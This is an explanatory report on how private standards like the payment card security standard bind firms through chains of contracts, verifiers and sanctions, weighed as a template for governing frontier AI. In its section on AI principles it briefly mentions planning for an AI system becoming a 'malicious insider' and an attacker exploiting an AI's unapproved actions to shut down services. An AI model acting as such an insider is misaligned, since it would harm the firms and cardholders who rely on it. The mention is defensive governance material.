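# Private standards enforced through commercial contracts as a template for AI safety

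## How private rules become binding through a chain of contracts

Private standards are rules that companies or associations write for other firms to follow. Most are optional, but a few bind nearly everyone in a trade because the owner of a service that firms depend on will deal only with firms that accept the rules. Card networks do this with their security standard, app stores with the review an app must pass before it goes on sale, and the domain name system with its private procedure for disputes over names. A firm that refuses the rules can lose access to the service without having broken any law.

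A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. *The Role of Standards in Enabling the AI Stack* (Yoo, 2026) describes how several governments have moved their emphasis from preventing harm to promoting growth, which is one reason to look to contracts for the safety of these models. Another reason is that several firms usually build and run an AI system together, so they need contracts with one another anyway.

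### The parts of a contract chain

A shop that takes card payments through Stripe, a payment company, must protect card numbers in ways that no law prescribes. The requirements come from the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS) and bind the shop through its contract. Stripe (2026) requires users of its financial services to comply with "Financial Provider Terms", which it defines to include the PCI standards. Those terms may change, and a shop accepts the new version by continuing to use the service. The shop must also repay Stripe for fines that Stripe pays because of the shop, except where Stripe's own negligence, fraud, misconduct or breach caused them.

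The rule-maker is the private body that writes and amends the standard, and it need not be the body that enforces it. The PCI Security Standards Council explains in *What is the involvement of the PCI SSC* (2013) that it manages the card standard and trains assessors but leaves enforcement to the card brands. *Where do I direct questions about complying with PCI standards?* lists six brands, each with its own compliance programme: American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard, UnionPay and Visa. Their networks are the chokepoint, a service that firms cannot easily do without and that its owner can refuse to provide.

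A flow-down clause requires a party to impose a rule on those it contracts with. When each party in a series must impose the same rule on the next, their contracts form a contract chain. For payment cards, the chain runs from the network to the acquirer, the bank that connects a merchant to the card networks and is responsible to them for that merchant. It continues to the merchant, often through a payment company, and then to the merchant's suppliers. Pay.com's *Legal & Compliance* terms, for example, allow a merchant to use only PCI-compliant service providers and software to handle cardholder data. Penalties pass down the same chain. When a merchant falls short, Visa charges the acquirer and forbids it to present the charge as one that Visa imposed on the merchant, but a clause like Stripe's still shifts the cost to the merchant. The duties are not always mutual, and the law firm BCLP,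 in *Reduce Potential Liability for Data Security Breaches by Negotiating Coverage*, advises merchants to check whether the bank and the processor have also promised to follow the standard.

A verifier must check compliance or decide disputes. This may be an outside assessor, a reviewer on the chokepoint's staff or a panel. Pay.com requires a new attestation of compliance from each merchant every year, and Pay.com, the bank and the card networks may inspect the merchant's systems and records on reasonable notice.

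Sanctions range from fines to exclusion, which means losing access to the chokepoint. A firm can be relieved of a fine and still be excluded. PNC's *Liability Waiver Terms* waive up to $100,000 per merchant number of a merchant's liability for a data breach, but the bank can still end the merchant's contract after the breach.

The right to appeal is often the weakest part of these arrangements. Pay.com may suspend an account, with or without notice, if it decides in its sole discretion that access poses a risk or if a card network requires the suspension. When the network requires it, the merchant usually has no contract with the network under which to object. The legal backstop consists of the statutes, courts and regulators that can support, review or override the private arrangement. Courts enforce the contracts, and Stripe's customers in Europe and Britain may also be able to take complaints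 about its regulated services to a financial ombudsman.

A voluntary code has a rule-maker and perhaps a verifier, but no sanction. Gupta (2024), in *Industry AI "Standards" May Be a Good Band-Aid*, described AI companies' early safety and disclosure practices this way, with each company free to choose what it disclosed. Meta disclosed the pre-training data for its first LLaMA model in the model card, a short fact sheet, but had not done so for Llama 2 when Gupta wrote. When a standard is written into law, a regulator or court imposes the penalty. A voluntary rule can later become law. Gupta points out that social media platforms set up complaint procedures voluntarily before the European Union's Digital Services Act required them.

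Contracts can make a voluntary standard binding without legislation. Visa's supplier code of conduct (2026) requires suppliers to follow industry best practices and standards on AI as well as the law. Cafaggi's *The Regulatory Functions of Transnational Commercial Contracts* explains what happens when a contract incorporates a whole code in this way. For example, a farmer who breaks a pesticide limit breaches both the sale contract and the food safety code. The buyer can claim damages or a lower price to compensate for its loss. Under the code, the farmer also faces warnings, fines, or temporary or permanent exclusion, which serve to restore compliance and deter further violations.

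Such arrangements are common. *The New Wal-Mart Effect* (Vandenbergh, 2007) studied 74 large firms in eight retail and industrial sectors and found that more than half imposed environmental requirements on their suppliers. Those firms accounted for more than 78 percent of sales by the top firms in their sectors. According to Vandenbergh's *Private Environmental Governance*, corporations report that supply contracts regulate their use of toxic substances more than the federal toxics statute does. These findings show how widespread the clauses are, but not how many suppliers obey them.

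### When a firm complies

A simple model helps with that. Let C be the yearly cost of complying, p the chance of detection, F the fine, e the chance of exclusion once the violation comes to light, and V the yearly value of access to the chokepoint. A firm that looks only at money complies when

C < p × (F + e × V)

A hypothetical firm would have to spend $300,000 a year to comply. If it doesn't comply, it has a 0.2 chance of being detected. Detection brings a $600,000 fine and a 0.05 chance of exclusion, which would end access worth $20 million a year. The expected penalty is 0.2 × ($600,000 + 0.05 × $20 million), or $320,000, so the firm complies. If the firm knows that exclusion never happens, the expected penalty falls to $120,000 and it does not comply. Without exclusion, the fine would have to exceed $1.5 million to make the firm comply.

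The margin in this example is thin. Compliance fails if the chance of exclusion drops below 4.5 percent or the chance of detection drops below 18.75 percent. The margin would be wider if exclusion lasted longer than the one year counted in the formula. With a three-year ban and no discounting of later years, the expected penalty rises to $720,000.

The formula also omits a third option, which is to give up the service. If C is greater than V, complying costs more than access is worth, so no level of enforcement will make the firm comply. Such a firm will either leave or break the rule and hope not to be caught. Small firms are more likely to be in this position when part of the compliance cost is fixed.

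The value of e depends on the enforcer's financial incentives. An acquirer that drops a merchant loses the merchant's fees, so it excludes a violator only if keeping the violator would cost more than the lost revenue. Suppose, again for illustration, that an acquirer earns $400,000 a year from a merchant and expects the merchant's poor security to cost it $150,000 in network charges, fraud losses and damage to its reputation. The acquirer would keep the merchant. Visa's practice of charging the acquirer therefore makes more sense, since it raises the cost of keeping a bad merchant for the one party that can cut the merchant off.

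Large customers would lose the most from being excluded, but they also bring in the most revenue, so the enforcer has the least reason to exclude them. The threat is more believable for a small merchant, even though it would lose less.

### Three tests

Regimes of this kind can do well on one measure and badly on another, so it helps to assess effectiveness, capture and exclusion separately.

Effectiveness covers both compliance and reduced harm. Every firm in a chain might pass its audit under a rule that does little about the danger, and a good rule might reduce harm even where many firms follow it only in part. Research on factory labour has not settled how closely the two are linked. In *Beyond Symbolic Responses to Private Politics*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2016) started from the observation that it was not clear whether codes of conduct and supplier monitoring could raise labour standards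 at all, and looked for the conditions under which they do. In *Cooperation and Punishment*, Amengual and Distelhorst (2020) raised the possibility that because buyers adopt social standards to keep their legitimacy, the programmes may placate critics and change nothing in the factory. Data on injuries, wages, emissions or stolen card numbers might settle that dispute, but audit pass rates cannot.

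Capture means bending rules or their enforcement towards the interests of one party, which may be the rule-maker. It can happen even when a rule also benefits the public. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask users for permission before tracking them, which gave users a real choice about their privacy. The rule also made other companies more reliant on Apple for advertising, while Apple was upgrading the advertising services it sold.

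In the model, exclusion is a sanction, but a firm can also lose access because it cannot afford to comply, and the test counts both. The regime is meant to exclude careless firms, but a drawback is that it can also exclude a careful firm that cannot pay for the paperwork, which may suit larger competitors. Morse and Raval (2012), in *Private ordering in light of the law*, judged that the card industry's private rules had worked well enough to keep cards a trusted way to pay, though breaches continued. They also found that large and small firms differ in their capacity to bear security costs, and they thought neither private rules nor legislation would easily solve this.

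### People outside the contracts

A contract binds those who sign it, and as a general rule only they can sue on it. A cardholder whose number leaks from a shop's computer has a contract with the bank that issued the card, but is a non-signatory to the chain of contracts that carries the security rule. Although the rule affects non-signatories, they ordinarily cannot demand an audit, collect the fine or object when the rule-maker relaxes the standard. Cafaggi observes that contracts which carry regulation aim at effects well beyond the people who sign them. Yet enforcement is left to the signatories, who may have little to lose when an outsider is hurt.

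None of the model's five quantities includes an outsider's loss. That loss counts only when it becomes a cost to a signatory, as when a court awards damages or customers leave. Much of the environmental contracting that Vandenbergh studied depended on customers. Campaign groups threatened large retailers and manufacturers with boycotts or bad publicity, and those firms passed the pressure down to suppliers abroad. This can work for harms that shoppers know and care about, but people who live beside the supplier's factory breathe its smoke even if nobody in the importing country is paying attention. Vandenbergh had trouble saying to whom the contracting parties should answer, and treated the buying firm's customers as the clear case.

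### Who chooses and pays the verifier

Non-signatories rely on the verifier more than anyone, because they cannot inspect the firm themselves. In many regimes the inspected firm chooses and pays the verifier, which gives the verifier a reason to please it. Short and Toffel, in *The Integrity of Private Third-Party Compliance Monitoring*, reviewed studies of financial, regulatory and supply-chain audits and concluded that monitors tend to be more lenient when they have a long relationship with the firm or could sell it other services.

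The best evidence on this comes from a two-year field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to commission pollution audits. The trial covered 473 plants, according to 3ie, an organisation that promotes impact evaluation. Plants in the control group continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the other 233, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and sent independent agencies to recheck a sample of their readings. In the second year they added a bonus for accuracy. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that auditors chosen and paid by the plants systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was typically higher. Auditors under the new system reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut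 their pollution. The experiment measured harm as well as compliance, which few studies do. Because the plants received the reforms as a package, it cannot cleanly separate the effect of changing who pays the auditors from the effect of the rechecks.

In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2015) looked more directly at who pays for audits, using nearly 17,000 audits of supplier factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid, and also when the same individual had audited the factory before. Payment terms were not random here, so factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways, but the result points in the same direction as the Gujarat result.

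A verifier who works for the company imposing the rules may have a reason to be too strict. An app store's own staff, for example, decide whether to admit apps that may compete with the store owner's products, and the owner could profit if they are strict with those apps.

Some regimes try to limit the conflict of interest while still letting firms choose their auditors. After a suspected data breach, a firm may have to hire a forensic investigator from an approved list. The firm signs the contract, but under Visa's *What To Do If Compromised* (2026), the investigator must have done no work for the firm in the past three years and must report directly to Visa. Proposals for AI include similar safeguards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the company they audit. It also calls for cooling-off periods when staff move between auditor and company,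 and for limits on selling other services. AEF-1, an early standard for evaluations of frontier AI, requires evaluators to disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence. Unlike the Gujarat reform, disclosure does not remove that dependence.

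## The payment card security standard and the contracts behind it

At first, each card network wrote its own security rules for merchants. Visa had the Cardholder Information Security Program and Mastercard had Site Data Protection, so a shop that took both cards had to follow two sets of rules. The networks agreed on a common standard, the first PCI DSS, in December 2004. On 7 September 2006 American Express, Discover, JCB, Mastercard and Visa founded the PCI Security Standards Council to maintain it, and the Council issued version 1.1 the same day.

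The PCI Security Standards Council's *Five Leading Payment Brands Unite to Strengthen Global Data Security* (2006) announced that the new Council would write the standard, set common audit procedures and certify assessors whom all five networks would recognise. The announcement called the Council independent, but the Council says its five founders share ownership and governance equally. Merchants, banks and equipment makers can join as participating organisations, which lets them comment on drafts and elect members of an advisory board but gives them no ownership share.

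Because each network kept its own enforcement, a merchant that accepted all five brands had to satisfy five security programmes under one standard. InfoLawGroup's *The Legal Implications, Risks and Problems of the PCI Data Security Standard*, written when version 1.1 was in force, reported that each programme had its own merchant categories, deadlines, paperwork and fines.

### From the network to the service provider

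Merchants normally have no contract with Visa, so it refers them to their agreements with their acquirers. Visa publishes the rules that govern its member banks but omits some security details from the public version. A merchant can therefore have duties under rules it cannot read in full.

The chain starts with the contract between the network and the acquirer, the bank that checks merchants' compliance. Under Mastercard's *Security Rules and Procedures Merchant Edition* (2025), an acquirer must explain the security programme to all but its smallest merchants, review their compliance documents and report on the largest ones twice a year. For smaller merchants, it must also show that it has a programme for managing risk. The acquirer must also follow either PCI DSS or ISO 27001, a general standard for information security, but Mastercard does not require it to prove that it complies, whereas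 many merchants must prove their compliance.

If a large merchant breaks the rules, Mastercard can fine the acquirer up to $25,000 for the first violation in a calendar year. The maximum doubles with each further violation and reaches $200,000 for the fourth. The networks call these charges "assessments", a word the industry also uses for audits. Mastercard can also have the merchant's contract terminated or end the acquirer's membership of the network. It has sole discretion to interpret the programme's rules.

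The acquirer passes these duties on through its contract with the merchant. Venable's *Payments Law Tool Kit* explains that the networks require banks to include certain provisions in their agreements with payment companies and merchants. Payment companies then pass the rules on to their own merchants. Solidgate, for example, tells its merchants on its *Data protection* page that their responsibilities after a suspected breach are set out in section 10.3 of Mastercard's rulebook, a section addressed to banks.

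At the bottom of the chain, merchants contract with service providers, the companies that store, process or transmit card data for them. InfoLawGroup warned that a provider typically had no duty to follow the standard unless the merchant's contract imposed one. Under Mastercard's 2025 rules, an acquiring bank must also check each provider's compliance and send Mastercard a new attestation every year. Mastercard can fine the bank for a provider's violations on the same scale as for violations by a large merchant. It also publishes a list of compliant providers and can remove a company from it.

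When the acquirer passes a fine on to a merchant, the merchant can recover the money from the provider that caused it only if their contract allows this. InfoLawGroup therefore advised merchants to get the same indemnity from their providers that they give the acquirer, so that a provider must repay any fine it causes.

### The twelve requirements, and one in detail

The standard groups its rules into twelve numbered requirements. Requirements 1 and 2 cover network defences and secure settings. Requirement 3 protects card data in storage and Requirement 4 in transit. Requirement 5 covers malicious software, and Requirement 6 covers the security of the firm's own systems and programs. Requirements 7, 8 and 9 restrict who can reach the data: staff may see only what their jobs require, each user must log in under their own identity, and the firm must control physical access. Requirement 10 calls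 for logs and monitoring, Requirement 11 for regular testing, and Requirement 12 for policies, including policies on suppliers.

Requirement 12.8 is the standard's own flow-down clause. In version 1.1, it required a merchant that shared card data with a service provider to have a contract obliging the provider to adhere to PCI DSS and acknowledge responsibility for the card data it held. The contract itself served as the evidence, but InfoLawGroup found that assessors disagreed about what it had to achieve. A strict assessor would want the merchant to confirm that the provider complied on the day the contract began. Another would accept the provider's promise to comply without checking it. A lenient one would pass the merchant even if the provider had known gaps, as long as the provider promised to close them by a reasonable date.

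One assessor went further and told InfoLawGroup's author that a letter saying the provider intended to comply eventually would be enough. The assessor said that the Council or the networks had approved this in writing, but could not produce the document. The author asked the Council, which declined to answer and referred the question to the networks. JCB, Discover and Mastercard did not reply. American Express left the decision to the assessor. Visa gave a partial answer that leaned towards leniency, but it probably would not have bound anyone, including Visa. A merchant could therefore pass or fail depending on which assessor it hired.

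Later versions narrowed the gap. Under version 4.0.1, a merchant must keep a list of its providers, investigate each one before hiring it, and have a written agreement in which the provider accepts responsibility for the card data it handles. The merchant must also check each provider's compliance status at least once every twelve months and record which requirements each side is responsible for. The assessor reads the agreements and the records of the yearly checks, then marks each item as in place, not in place, not applicable or not tested. Those records often include the provider's own attestation of compliance.

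A shop might have signed agreements with all five of its providers but checked only four of them in the past year. It passes the item on agreements but fails the one on monitoring, and that one failure makes it non-compliant. If it then checks the fifth provider and finds that the provider does not comply, the shop has met the monitoring item. But any requirement the provider was meeting on the shop's behalf now counts as unmet, so the provider's promise to improve is no longer enough.

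### What changed on 31 March 2025

The Council published version 4.0 in March 2022 and gave firms three years to prepare for most of its new requirements. Version 4.0.1, published in June 2024, corrected and clarified the text without adding requirements or changing the deadline. Version 4.0 had required firms to install patches for critical and high-severity software flaws within a month. One correction in 4.0.1 limited that rule to critical flaws.

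Fifty-one requirements became mandatory on 31 March 2025. Some of the most demanding concern online payment pages, where attackers plant code that copies card numbers as customers type them. A merchant must now authorise all scripts that run on its payment page, keep an inventory of them and use a tool that detects unauthorised changes. Another rule requires multi-factor authentication, such as a password plus a code from a phone, for nearly all access to the systems that hold card data. Previously, people already inside the company's network needed it only if they were administrators. Firms must also use automated tools to review their logs.

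Two months before the deadline, the Council dropped the rules on scripts from the questionnaire for online shops that outsource all their card handling. It instead asked those shops to confirm that their sites were not susceptible to script attacks. This spared small shops technical work, but many may struggle to know whether the confirmation is true.

### Who checks, and who pays for the check

All merchants must meet the standard unless a network exempts them, but how much proof they must give depends mainly on how many card payments they take. Mastercard divides merchants into four levels.

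| Level | Mastercard and Maestro transactions a year | Yearly check | Maximum fine, from first to fourth violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 6 million | Full assessment by a certified assessor | $25,000 to $200,000 |
| 2 | More than 1 million, up to 6 million | Self-assessment, with a certified assessor for some questionnaires | $25,000 to $200,000 |
| 3 | More than 20,000, up to 1 million, counting online sales only | Self-assessment, which the acquirer reviews | $10,000 to $80,000 |
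| 4 | All other merchants | Self-assessment, with no proof owed to Mastercard | None listed |

Mastercard also puts a merchant in Level 1, 2 or 3 if the merchant meets Visa's criteria for that level, and can move any merchant to Level 1 if it sees a risk to the system. Visa merged its two lowest levels in April 2024, so its Level 3 now covers every merchant with up to a million transactions a year.

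In a full assessment, the assessor examines systems and documents, interviews staff and writes a Report on Compliance. In a self-assessment, the merchant answers a questionnaire and signs a statement that the answers are true. The questionnaire is far shorter for a merchant that sends its customers to a payment company's page than for one that stores card numbers.

The outside assessors are called Qualified Security Assessors, and the Council can withdraw their certification for poor work. The merchant chooses the assessor and pays the fee, the same arrangement that led auditors in Gujarat to under-report pollution. Mastercard recommends but does not require that firms rotate the individuals who assess them. A Level 1 merchant can also use an Internal Security Assessor, an employee of its own whom the Council has certified. Mastercard's *Site Data Protection Program and PCI* page is looser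 than the 2025 rulebook and allows an executive of the merchant to sign the Level 1 attestation, unless the law forbids it. If Mastercard applies the looser wording, even its largest merchants can attest to their own compliance.

Because the networks control enforcement, they can also excuse firms from the standard, even though the Council wrote it. Mastercard lets merchants skip the yearly proof of compliance if, for example, at least 75 percent of their transactions go through terminals that read chip cards. These merchants must also not store sensitive data such as PINs, must have had no breach for three years, and must test a breach response plan. In March 2025 Mastercard announced a broader exemption for Levels 3 and 4. Under its *Compliance and Validation Exemption Program* (2025), merchants at these levels that meet similar conditions and use a defined set of security tools no longer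 have to comply with PCI DSS at all.

This may well protect a small shop better than a questionnaire its owner barely understands. But the merchant can get the tools only through its acquirer. An acquirer that charges for them would have a financial reason to recommend the exemption, and it must also confirm that the merchant qualifies.

### What happens after a breach

Suppose a shop discovers malicious software on its checkout system. Visa requires a report within three calendar days. Mastercard gives the acquirer 24 hours and requires it to write the same deadline into its contracts with merchants and other agents. The acquirer must then send Mastercard the card numbers at risk within 72 hours. The networks use such lists to warn the issuers (the banks that gave customers their cards), which can then watch the accounts or replace the cards.

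Either network may then demand a forensic investigation. Mastercard allows 72 hours to hire an approved investigator, and Visa allows five business days to sign the contract. Both require a first report within five business days after that and a final one within ten business days of the end of the investigation. Mastercard forbids the acquirer to edit the report or let the merchant edit it, and can ask to see the drafts. If the work takes more than four full months, Visa may charge $10,000 a month when the breach involves a large merchant, or a single fee of $3,000 for a small one. Visa can also fine a bank up to $100,000 per incident for missing a deadline or another step, though for the smallest merchants the fine starts at $5,000.

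Mastercard may let the acquirer investigate a small breach itself, without the full procedure, if fewer than 50,000 accounts are at risk, the merchant is below Level 1 and has had no other breach in three years, and the merchant's payment system is not connected to anyone else's. This creates a conflict of interest, because the acquirer could be fined over the breach it is investigating. The conflict is limited, since Mastercard charges for replacement cards only when a breach affects at least 50,000 accounts.

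The investigator's findings largely determine the bill. Mastercard can fine the acquirer up to $100,000 for each PCI requirement that the merchant violated. It can also charge for part of what the issuers spent on replacing cards and watching accounts. Its method amounts to

R = k × (N × a − d)

where R is the reimbursement, N is the number of accounts at risk, a is an amount per account that Mastercard sets, d is a deductible for cards that were due for replacement anyway, and k is 1, ½ or 0. The value of k depends mostly on the merchant's technology. It falls to ½ if at least 75 percent of the merchant's transactions, and of those in the breach, went through chip-reading terminals, and to 0 if the share was at least 95 percent. To qualify, the merchant must also have had no other breach in the previous year and must not have stored sensitive data.

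The value of *a* is not in the rulebook, so these figures are only an illustration. With 100,000 accounts, $3 per account and a deductible of $60,000, the reimbursement is $240,000. The charge would be $120,000 if the merchant had chip terminals for 80 percent of its transactions, and zero at 95 percent. If the investigator found three violations, the acquirer could also owe up to $300,000 in fines. Chip terminals do not automatically reduce these fines, but Mastercard may lower or waive the charges if an assessor shows that the merchant complied with PCI DSS at the time of the breach.

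Visa began charging acquirers for such losses in October 2006 (CU Times, 2006), within weeks of the Council's founding. The public figures are old and come from law firms rather than from Visa. InfoLawGroup's *VISA Phases Out the Account Data Compromise Recovery (ADCR) Process* (2013) reported that Visa had raised the charge for replacing a card from $1 to $2.50, so a breach of 100,000 cards would cost $250,000 instead of $100,000. Visa also charged for fraud on the stolen numbers. The charges applied only if at least 15,000 accounts were at risk, the recoverable losses reached $150,000 and the merchant had broken a security rule in a way that could have exposed the data. The law firm Alston & Bird reported that Visa replaced the flat amount in 2015 with three tiers based on the size of the issuer.

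Visa's 2012 rule change also shows how little notice a merchant may get. Visa released the new rules in October but applied them to breach alerts sent after 14 May. The old rules had set the threshold for liability at 10,000 exposed accounts. InfoLawGroup pointed out that a merchant with 12,000 exposed accounts might have paid over the summer under the old rules, then learned that it should have owed nothing.

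The right to appeal belongs to the acquirer, which has 30 days to object to Mastercard's decision, must pay a non-refundable $5,000 fee and may argue only that Mastercard departed from its own rules. Mastercard decides the appeal, and its procedure allows no further appeal. If the acquirer loses, Mastercard takes the money from the acquirer's account without needing to sue.

The acquirer then seeks repayment from the merchant. Merchant agreements typically contain an indemnity, a promise to repay the acquirer for losses the merchant causes, and InfoLawGroup found that breach costs usually reached the merchant this way. Because the acquirer can expect to recover its costs, it has less reason to check merchants carefully, but it still bears the loss if the merchant goes bankrupt, as well as any loss above a cap the merchant has negotiated. Issuers may not recover everything either, since Mastercard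 offers only partial reimbursement and need not pay out more than it collects.

The merchant's obligations continue after the bill. Mastercard may move the merchant to Level 1, whatever its size, and the merchant must prove full compliance within 180 days of the end of the investigation. An acquirer that drops the merchant may also list it and its owners in MATCH, a Mastercard database of terminated merchants that every Mastercard acquirer must use. A listing can lead many other acquirers to refuse the merchant, although it does not formally bar them from accepting it and each must make its own decision.

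### How the standard treats AI

Merchants and payment companies now use AI to detect fraud, write software, read logs and make purchases for customers. The PCI Security Standards Council has responded with a set of principles for AI in payment systems. Nearly all of them are guidance. The one principle that uses "must" restates the existing requirement that an AI system within the scope of a PCI standard meet that standard, however hard the system is to understand.

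Several principles apply familiar security rules to AI. A firm should give an AI system only the access it needs, with its own credentials that the firm can track and revoke. The firm should also keep passwords and cryptographic keys away from the system, test it before and throughout its use, and be able to disable it easily. When an AI agent pays on a customer's behalf, the Council suggests giving it a single-use card number or a payment token that stands in for the real number, so that a leak does less damage.

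Other principles deal with the system's ability to act. The Council advises firms to keep a person involved in creating and releasing software, and to hold a named individual responsible for what the AI does. An AI system should not approve decisions that require someone to accept formal responsibility, though it can supply information for them. Where possible, the firm should log the system's prompts and reasoning in enough detail for an auditor to follow them. The firm should also plan for the AI becoming a "malicious insider". The Council accepts that the AI may take some actions without prior approval, such as isolating a computer during an attack, but warns that an attacker could exploit this power to shut down services.

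The existing chain of contracts already covers AI companies that receive card data. If a merchant sends card numbers to an AI company's model, that company becomes a service provider, and Requirement 12.8 obliges the merchant to have a written agreement with it and to check its compliance every year. The assessor can ask for the same evidence as for a hosting company. But an AI company that never handles card data and cannot affect its security has no duties under PCI DSS, even if its model is dangerous in other ways.

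## What the payment card standard has achieved and who pays for it

Many firms pass their yearly PCI DSS assessment and then let some of their security controls lapse before the next one. Verizon, a telecoms company that also employs PCI assessors, has tracked this for more than a decade. According to its *2024 Payment Security Report*, the share of firms with every required control in place fell from 43.4 percent in 2020 to 32.4 percent in 2022 and 14.3 percent in 2023.

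These figures come from interim checks, which assessors carry out several months before the final assessment of the year. Nearly all of the firms had passed an earlier assessment, so the figures show how many were still compliant at the interim check, not how many went on to pass the final assessment. Six assessor companies supplied the reports. The sample leaves out merchants that assess themselves, as most small shops do, and Verizon does not claim that the sample represents all firms.

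The sample also seems to be small, since the published percentages fit 11 firms out of 34 in 2022 and 9 out of 63 in 2023. Even if assessors had picked the firms at random, the true share could be from about 19 to 49 percent in 2022 and from 8 to 25 percent in 2023. Verizon thinks the 2023 figure is low partly because firms were busy preparing for version 4.0 of the standard. The longer series has no steady trend either, with shares of 55.4 percent in 2016 and 27.9 percent in 2019. Verizon's later page, *PCI DSS requirements for banks*, still gives 14.3 percent as the current figure, so it is too early to tell how firms are doing under version 4.0.

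Full compliance is a strict measure, because a single missing control counts as failure. The version of the standard in force in 2023 had 252 requirements. A firm with a 99 percent chance of meeting each one would meet all of them only about 8 percent of the time, if failures were independent. Verizon therefore also reports the share of controls that were missing. That share fell from 6.8 percent in 2015 to 4.5 percent in 2023, even though the proportion of sampled firms in full compliance also fell, from nearly half to one in seven.

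Compliance varied by requirement. In 2023, 90.5 percent of firms met all the rules on protecting card data in transit, but only 47.6 percent met all the rules on regular security testing. About 15 percent did not have a proper list of their service providers, and a firm without one cannot reliably pass the standard down to its suppliers.

### A flawed comparison with public law

In *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS*, Park and Hastings (2025) blamed weak enforcement for these results. They compared PCI DSS with three public regimes and gave each a success rate. PCI DSS had the lowest, at 32 percent, which is Verizon's figure for 2022. The others were 92 percent for HIPAA, the American health data law; 87 percent for the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law; and 70 percent for NIS2, an EU cybersecurity directive.

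The ranking does not work, because only the PCI DSS figure measures compliance. Park and Hastings had no compliance rates for HIPAA or the GDPR, so they used a formula based on penalties:

success rate = 1 − 10,000 × (penalties ÷ organisations)

For HIPAA in 2022, the paper counts 22 penalty cases among an estimated 2.5 to 3 million organisations. For the GDPR, it counts 493 fines among 36.7 million companies, including 3.8 million in Turkey, which is not in the EU. It multiplies the rates by 10,000 to make rare events easier to read, as public health researchers do. A rate of 0.13 fines per 10,000 companies is meaningful, but subtracting 0.13 from 1 does not give the share of companies that comply, because the result changes with the multiplier.

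| Multiplier | HIPAA "success rate" | GDPR "success rate" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | About 99% | About 99% |
| 10,000 (used in the paper) | 91% to 93% | 87% |
| 100,000 | 12% to 27% | −34% |

The formula also gives higher scores when enforcement is weaker. A law whose regulator never punished anyone would score 100 percent, and HIPAA's score would fall to between 82 and 85 percent if its regulator doubled the number of cases. Park and Hastings cite a survey that measured compliance with one GDPR duty directly and found that in 2019 only 42 percent of organisations could answer people's requests for their own data within the legal time limit.

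The NIS2 figure measures something different, the share of EU member states that have written the directive into national law. The deadline was October 2024. Eight of the 27 had done so by May 2025, and a projection put the number at 19, or 70 percent, by the end of that year. This doesn't show how many companies comply, because a country can pass the law before any company in it does.

Park and Hastings's better point, which does not depend on the ranking, is that acquirers hesitate to punish their own customers. They propose an independent supervisor that would publish which firms comply. This would help cardholders, who currently have no easy way to find out. Park and Hastings are less keen on higher fines, because some merchants might stop taking cards.

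One estimate puts the maximum PCI penalty at $1.2 million a year, against $5.4 billion under the GDPR for a company the size of Meta. But the PCI figure includes only monthly fines for non-compliance, not the charges after a breach, which came to more than $13 million for one shoe retailer.

### Whether compliance prevents breaches

The standard is meant to prevent theft of card data, but there is little evidence that it does. The PCI Security Standards Council has argued that a fully compliant company cannot be breached, so any breached company cannot have been compliant. Vijayan (2015) called this argument circular but noted that Verizon's data seemed to support it. In three years of assessments and investigations, Verizon had not found a single company that was fully compliant when it was breached.

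That result is weaker evidence than it seems, because few firms comply fully at any given moment. Verizon's 2015 study found that 80 percent of firms failed their interim check, according to Digital Transactions. If compliance made no difference to the risk of a breach, each breached firm would still have an 80 percent chance of being non-compliant, and there would be an 11 percent chance that none in a group of ten complied. Investigators also examine a firm more closely after a breach than an assessor does on an ordinary visit, so they are more likely to find a missing control.

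A comparison group helps with the first problem. In an earlier Verizon study, which Prince (2010) reported in eWeek, breached organisations were 50 percent less likely to be compliant than ordinary PCI clients. eWeek's *PCI-DSS Compliance Helps Prevent Data Breaches Despite IT Doubts* (2011) reports that in a survey by the Ponemon Institute, a research firm, 64 percent of compliant organisations had had no breach of card data in two years, against 38 percent of the others.

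Both results suggest a benefit, but neither shows that the standard caused it. A company with a good security team is more likely to pass an assessment and less likely to suffer a breach, whatever the standard requires. The survey also relied on firms to report their own breaches, and firms with poor monitoring may not know of theirs. PR Newswire's *New Study Finds PCI DSS Compliant Companies Suffer Fewer Data Breaches* reported that 88 percent of respondents did not accept that compliance reduces breaches.

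Forensic reports show which controls were missing when thieves got in. In the PCI Security Standards Council's *Preventing Data Breaches* (2022), half of the failures that investigators linked to breaches fell under Requirement 6, on secure systems and software. This suggests that firms should spend money on Requirement 6 first, but it cannot show how much safer that would make them, since nearly half of the firms in Verizon's 2023 sample also fell short on it at their interim check.

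A stronger study would follow similar firms before and after a rule changed for only some of them. Researchers have done this for the American state laws that require firms to tell people about data breaches, since states passed them at different times between 2003 and 2018. *Do US State Breach Notification Laws Decrease Firm Data Breaches?* found no fall in the number or size of breaches after the laws took effect. So public rules on data security do not automatically work better than private ones. For PCI DSS, the card networks could compare merchants just above and just below the transaction counts that trigger a full assessment, and they hold much of the data needed to do so.

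### Certificates that failed

Target, an American retailer, passed its PCI assessment in September 2013. Two months later, attackers used a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor to enter its network. They installed software on the checkout systems to copy card numbers as customers paid, and took data on 40 million cards.

Either the assessor missed serious weaknesses, which would be a failure of the verifier, or Target developed them within about ten weeks, which would show how quickly a yearly certificate can go out of date. The contractor was also outside the contract chain. It did not handle card data, so the standard's flow-down clause at the time did not apply to it.

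Many online shops must have an outside service scan their websites for security flaws, and the Council approves companies to do this. In *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020) tested six scanning services, four of them approved by the Council. They built a fake online shop with 35 security flaws, 29 of which a remote scan should be able to find. They hired each service to scan the shop and fixed only what it required before it would certify the shop.

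All six certified the shop while it still had major flaws. The best service found 21 of the 29 flaws and the worst found 7. The versions of the shop that the approved services certified still had between 7 and 18 flaws. None of the six noticed that attackers could enter database commands in the login form, a common way to steal customer records. One approved service cost $2,995 a year and another cost $495, but they used the same scanning system and gave the same results.

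The researchers then scanned 1,203 real shopping sites, looking only for flaws they could detect without disturbing the sites. At least one violation that should have prevented certification appeared on 86 percent of them. Merchants choose their own scanning service, as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors, but the scanning study did not test whether this caused the poor results. Some services may instead have had weak software.

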